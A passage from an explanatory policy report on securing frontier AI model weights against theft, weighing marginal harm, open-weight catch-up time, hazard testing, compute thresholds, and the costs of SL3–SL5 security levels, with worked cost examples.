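One server can handle many requests at once, so the state might need fewer servers, but the difference between the two uses would still be enormous. The need for computing power therefore does little to stop a small group from misusing a stolen weapons model, though it largely prevents such a group from using a stolen research model to catch up with a leading laboratory. Criminals might not pay for the server at all, since they already run models at other companies' expense.

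A thief may also find a smaller version easier to run. The Mistral leaker posted a "quantised" copy, which stores each number less precisely so the file takes up less memory. This usually reduces quality somewhat, but the users who tested the copy were still impressed.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A theft adds harm only until freely available models catch up with the stolen one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

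**Example – Stealing a model two months after its release**

Each month, a criminal group could cause €10 million more harm and make €0.5 million more profit with a new model than with the best open-weight model. Stealing the new model would cost the group €1 million.

If open-weight models catch up after four months, a theft on the day of release adds €40 million of harm and earns the thief €2 million. A theft two months later adds €20 million of harm and earns the thief €1 million, which barely covers the cost of the attack.

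If catching up takes a year, a theft two months after release still adds €100 million of harm and brings in €5 million.

A short lag thus lowers the required level of security under both views, since the public loses less from a theft and the thief gains less. It also affects how attackers plan. Operations in RAND's OC4 category can last a year, so a state that started one today to steal a particular model might get it long after an equally good one was free. The state would do better to gain lasting access inside the developer and take whatever model is newest. It would then be more interested in the developer than in any single model, and lowering the security of older models could be a mistake if that gave the state a way to reach new ones.

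The estimates are averages, and a model can be well behind in one field and ahead in another. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Among specialised biological models, the published ones may never catch up. If developers keep leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data of the models they publish, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2, a stolen copy of model B could remain uniquely dangerous for years.

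The lag could also grow. If Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying American models, better protection against distillation would slow them down. Chinese export controls could also keep these companies' best models off the internet. A stolen model would then stay ahead for longer, so the marginal harm of the theft and the model's value to a thief would both rise. A regulator that had relaxed its requirements because of a four-month lag would have to tighten them again.

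Marginal harm can also fall for the bad reason that everyone already has the dangerous ability. Ding and Anderson report, citing the security company CrowdStrike, that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The hackers did not need to steal the model, so stricter security for an equally capable closed model would not have prevented those attacks.

The example also spreads the harm evenly over the months, although much of the damage from a cyber model could come in the first few weeks, before defenders have patched their systems. A four-month lag is long enough for that damage to occur, or for someone to start an epidemic. The harm would be hardly less serious if others could have done the same in the fifth month.

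### Why four months may matter more for AI research

A theft usually gives a thief who is four months behind about four months of progress, but those months can be worth much more if the stolen model speeds up AI research.

**Example – Four months at double speed**

A leading company finishes a model that doubles the speed of its research. A rival state's laboratory is four months behind and works at normal speed.

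If the laboratory steals nothing, it has its own version of the model after four months. In that time, the leading company has made as much progress as it used to make in eight. The laboratory is still four months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled.

If the laboratory steals the model on the first day and can use it as well as the company can, the two stay level. The theft saves the laboratory eight months of ordinary progress.

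If research sped up further, the gap would grow again, so the lag in months becomes a poor measure of what a thief gains once AI does much of the research. No known theft has tested any of this, but the real gain would probably be smaller than in the example, because the laboratory would still need enough computing power and a way to fit the model into its work.

Open-weight models also reduce the harm less in this case. Suppose an equally good research model becomes free to download after four months. Stealing the original is then pointless. But a state that stole it on the first day keeps the better models it has trained by then, and can use those to train the next ones. Most of the benefit of strict security for a research model therefore comes in the first weeks after training.

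## Whether hazard and interest can be known in time, and what more security costs

Hazard is easier to measure than attacker interest because a developer can test its own model for dangerous abilities but has no such test for the intentions of a foreign intelligence service. The tests still often give unclear results for models close to a threshold.

### Testing for hazard

Nobody can safely test a model by letting volunteers build a biological weapon with it, so developers use substitutes, such as asking the model to plan how to obtain a virus or having experts try to get dangerous help from it. They then have to judge how well success at these tasks predicts success at building a weapon.

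Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the CBRN-3 weapons threshold to need only ASL-2. Opus 4 performed clearly better on the substitute tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It did rule out a need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

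Anthropic had started preparing after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it expected the next models to be near the threshold and wanted time to improve its safeguards. It also said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. That makes precaution attractive, since a company can relax security that proves unnecessary but can't undo a theft.

The costs for model C, the weapons chatbot, and model D, which automates AI research, show roughly how much doubt justifies stricter security.

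**Example – Acting on a suspicion**

A developer suspects that its new model is as dangerous as model C. If the suspicion is wrong, the model is harmless.

SL3 costs €10 million a year. If the model is like C, SL3 prevents about €125 million more harm a year than SL2, so it is worth buying if the model has more than about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous.

If the developer instead suspects that the model is like D, SL3 is worth buying when the probability of that is above about 3 per cent, and SL4 is the best choice above about 13 per cent.

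"Cannot rule out" is thus a reasonable test for a moderate increase in security, provided the developer means a chance of several per cent. The developer should have somewhat stronger evidence for SL4. Anthropic did not publish a probability for Opus 4. To avoid encouraging misuse, it also withheld details of the weapons scenarios it had studied, which made its judgement harder for outsiders to check.

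More testing has not removed the doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

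If this continues, a precautionary rule will put every leading general-purpose model at the higher level, and the tests will no longer help distinguish between them. Anthropic found that it could afford this at ASL-3. Taking the same precaution is much more expensive when the threshold in doubt calls for protection against states. Anthropic had such doubts about the research threshold in 2026, after dropping the rule that would have required at least ASL-4.

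### Estimating attacker interest

Evidence about attackers' interest comes from threat intelligence, which is information about who they are, how they work and what they are after. Security companies collect it from break-ins they investigate, and governments add what their spies learn.

RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intruders also stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

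**Example – One attempt in twenty**

States have an 80 per cent chance of trying to steal model D in a given year, but investigators detect only one attempt in 20. A regulator that relies on detected attempts puts the chance at 4 per cent.

With that figure, SL3 appears to cost €59 million a year in total and SL4 €71 million, so the regulator chooses SL3. The true costs are €515 million for SL3 and €185 million for SL4.

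If investigators had detected one attempt in ten, the regulator would have estimated 8 per cent and correctly chosen SL4.

A regulator could correct for the bias if it knew what share of attempts go undetected, but it can't observe that share. The share also varies between companies. A company with poor monitoring will record few attacks, so a rule based on recorded attempts would require the least security from the companies that are worst at detecting them. Threat intelligence is even weaker for a model like B, because hardly anyone watches for attacks on a small biology laboratory.

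States' general capacity for cyberattacks is better documented than their interest in particular models. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. RAND also points out that an attack can be cheap for a state that already has the tools, because those tools are reusable. A state may therefore try to steal a model that seems too unimportant to justify the full cost of developing an attack.

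Public claims can also exaggerate attackers' interest. A government that wants support for its AI industry has a reason to stress foreign spying, and so does a company that wants protection from competitors. But the most capable state operations are secret, so observers probably underestimate the interest behind them more often than they overestimate it. Hazard tests can also be wrong in either direction, but a developer can at least repeat them with better methods.

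### Training compute as a substitute for both

Hazard and attacker interest are both hard to measure, so some rules, including California's SB 53, instead use training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Larger general-purpose models do tend to be more dangerous and more attractive to thieves.

The US government used training compute as a threshold in January 2025, in what would have been the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The controls applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Exporters would have needed authorisation to send these weights to many countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries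 could have used an exception, unless the destination was under an arms embargo. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* adds that the rule left out open-weight models and set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier places abroad.

The rule was based on both hazard and interest, but it used a single number to represent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber attacks. It also mentioned military and intelligence uses, which would interest a rival state, and the need to maintain American technological leadership.

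The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and promised a replacement. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

A compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions, as the four models from the cost comparison illustrate.

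**Example – One threshold for four models**

A rule requires SL4 for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and SL2 for all others. The compute figures are invented, and the extra cost is in millions of euros a year.

| Model | Training operations | Level under the rule | Lowest-cost level | Extra cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: video generator | 2 × 10²⁶ | SL4 | SL2 | 58.6 |
| B: biological design model | 10²⁴ | SL2 | SL3 | 71.5 |
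| C: chatbot that helps novices build weapons | 5 × 10²⁵ | SL2 | SL3 | 114.8 |
| D: model that automates AI research | 10²⁷ | SL4 | SL4 | 0 |

Moving the threshold would not solve the problem, because A used more compute than B and C but needs less security. B is dangerous because of the data it learned from, which the amount of compute doesn't reflect.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 will take a quarter of that in 2027. Distillation causes a similar problem, since it can give a small model abilities that would normally take more compute to train.

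Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, since developers know it in advance. A regulator could require early tests and a security plan for models above a certain amount of compute, then set the required security level based on the test results. The regulator would need another trigger for models like B, such as training on the genomes of viruses that infect people.

### What SL4 adds to SL3

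Accurate measurement matters more for higher security levels. At SL3, a company already keeps the weights in a few controlled places, watches for unusual activity and makes staff use software that limits copying. At SL4, the company assumes that a state may get past that software.

| | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, on dedicated devices | Isolated, with fewer means of communication and protection against eavesdropping |
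| Access to the weights | Through restricted software | Through specialised hardware at every external interface |
| Data leaving the system | Monitoring for unusual activity | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| Weights in use | No special hardware protection | Confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor, where available |
| Backup protection | Two independent security layers | Four |

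RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels, and possibly to require changes to how companies set up data centres. A researcher studying a model's inner workings may have to wait for someone to review a new tool, because every extra program that accesses the weights gives attackers another possible way in. Staff cannot take their own devices near the weights, and the company has to prioritise preventing leaks over other goals.

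The cost of more security depends on how a company uses its model. For example, limiting output to a slow connection can let useful text through while making it impractical to copy the weights, which are far larger than most answers.

**Example – A terabyte through a narrow connection**

If a model's weights take up one terabyte and hardware limits all output to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who used the whole connection would need about 116 days to copy the weights. The same connection could carry roughly 17,000 words of answers a second, which is plenty for a research team.

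A public service with millions of users might need 100 times as much. At that rate, the thief could copy the weights in a little over a day.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would do little good and cause severe disruption. The experts had a similar dispute over whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights.

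Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind as part of ASL-3. It expected to eventually lower them enough that stealing the weights before the company noticed would be very hard. To set the limits up, the company also had to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect attacks in general. Developers can therefore adopt weaker forms of some SL4 measures before they need all of SL4.

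### Buildings, chips and staff

Companies have to begin some security measures years before they know which models will need them. The first draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, focuses on these measures because companies cannot add them "on short notice".

- **Buildings:** The rooms from which staff can reach protected models need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. Windows are generally forbidden. Builders should include as much of the shielding as possible from the start.
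- **Chips:** AI chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Manufacturers have to include this protection before they finalise a chip's design, so developers must ask for it years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips still fell short.
- **Staff:** Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected rooms at all times. Private companies cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as governments can, so they may need official help or new laws.

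The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, but even that may be too slow. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models catch up in about four months. If so, a company that waits for test results will activate SL5 after much of the marginal harm from a theft has passed. By then, a thief who stole a research model could already have used it to train better ones.

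A developer should therefore use different evidence to decide when to prepare for a security level and when to activate it. It can start preparing when it expects to build a dangerous model within a few years, and activate the level before training a model that might cross the threshold. It can relax the level later if tests show that the model is below the threshold.

**Example – The value of starting early**

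Building SL4 from nothing takes three years, but a company that has prepared can activate it in six months. For a company that holds models like D, each month at SL4 instead of SL3 saves €27.5 million after security costs.

Preparing early brings SL4 forward by 30 months, which saves €825 million if the company needs SL4. If early preparation costs an extra €100 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of needing SL4 is above about 12 per cent.

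Starting early is also risky, because a company may build the wrong thing. The draft keeps the most sensitive systems in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted storage devices. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to change their methods or stop training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough to avoid these changes.

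### Protecting every valuable model

A government could avoid having to measure hazard by requiring the highest achievable security level for every valuable model. No dangerous model would then get too little security because of a misleading test, provided it met the definition of "valuable", which models like B might not.

Stronger security is affordable up to a point. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, and it had added more than 100 controls. It later called the costs to its operations reasonable, but warned that the safeguards it had planned for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. RAND expected cost and effort to rise significantly from one security level to the next.

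Companies can spread some of the cost by keeping several models in the same protected building. But even if adding a harmless video generator like A to an existing SL4 site cost €10 million a year instead of €60 million, the added security would still prevent only about €1.4 million of harm a year.

Extending the strictest controls to harmless models can also make the dangerous ones less secure, because more people need access to the building and the security team has more programs to check. Thiergart and colleagues keep lower-risk models outside the weight enclaves even in their design for SL5. A model inside an enclave can plan an experiment, for example, and less capable models outside can carry it out. Most research can then continue at a reasonable speed, while the strictest controls apply to only a few systems.

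A blanket rule makes more sense for a narrow group of models that are all fairly likely to be dangerous. In the earlier example, SL4 was the best choice when the chance that a model was like D exceeded about 13 per cent. That could justify SL4 for every model trained to do AI research at the leading companies, but not for every model that a competitor would want.

### When rivals protect similar models badly

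Google DeepMind argues that strict security has limited value unless the whole field adopts it. The strength of this argument depends on how many companies hold similar models and how many of those companies a thief can attack.

**Example – Five companies with the same model**

Five companies hold equally capable models, and a state makes one independent attempt to steal each model's weights. Each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success against a company at SL3 and a 15 per cent chance against one at SL4.

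| Companies at SL4 | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One | 98% |
| Four | 79% |
| All five | 56% |

The first company to move to SL4 lowers the state's chance by about one percentage point. The last lowers it by more than 23.

If a single theft does all the damage, the argument is therefore largely correct for a company in the first one's position, which would pay the full cost of SL4 for almost no reduction in risk. But the last company's security matters a great deal, so the same figures support a rule that covers all five.

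The first company's security is worth more if its model is better than the others, because a state that steals a rival's older model still lacks the new one. The company's security is also worth more against criminals who can attack only one or two companies, or if each theft adds new victims. A developer that uses the argument to justify weaker security should have to show that the other models are equivalent and that the likely thieves could get them.

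A common rule would be harder to agree on if the companies were in different countries, because each government would want proof that the others were complying. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware built to keep control of the weights could provide some of that proof by letting outsiders verify commitments about where a model runs and who can use it. This research agenda also calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Until such hardware is available, governments would have to rely mainly on inspections and audits.
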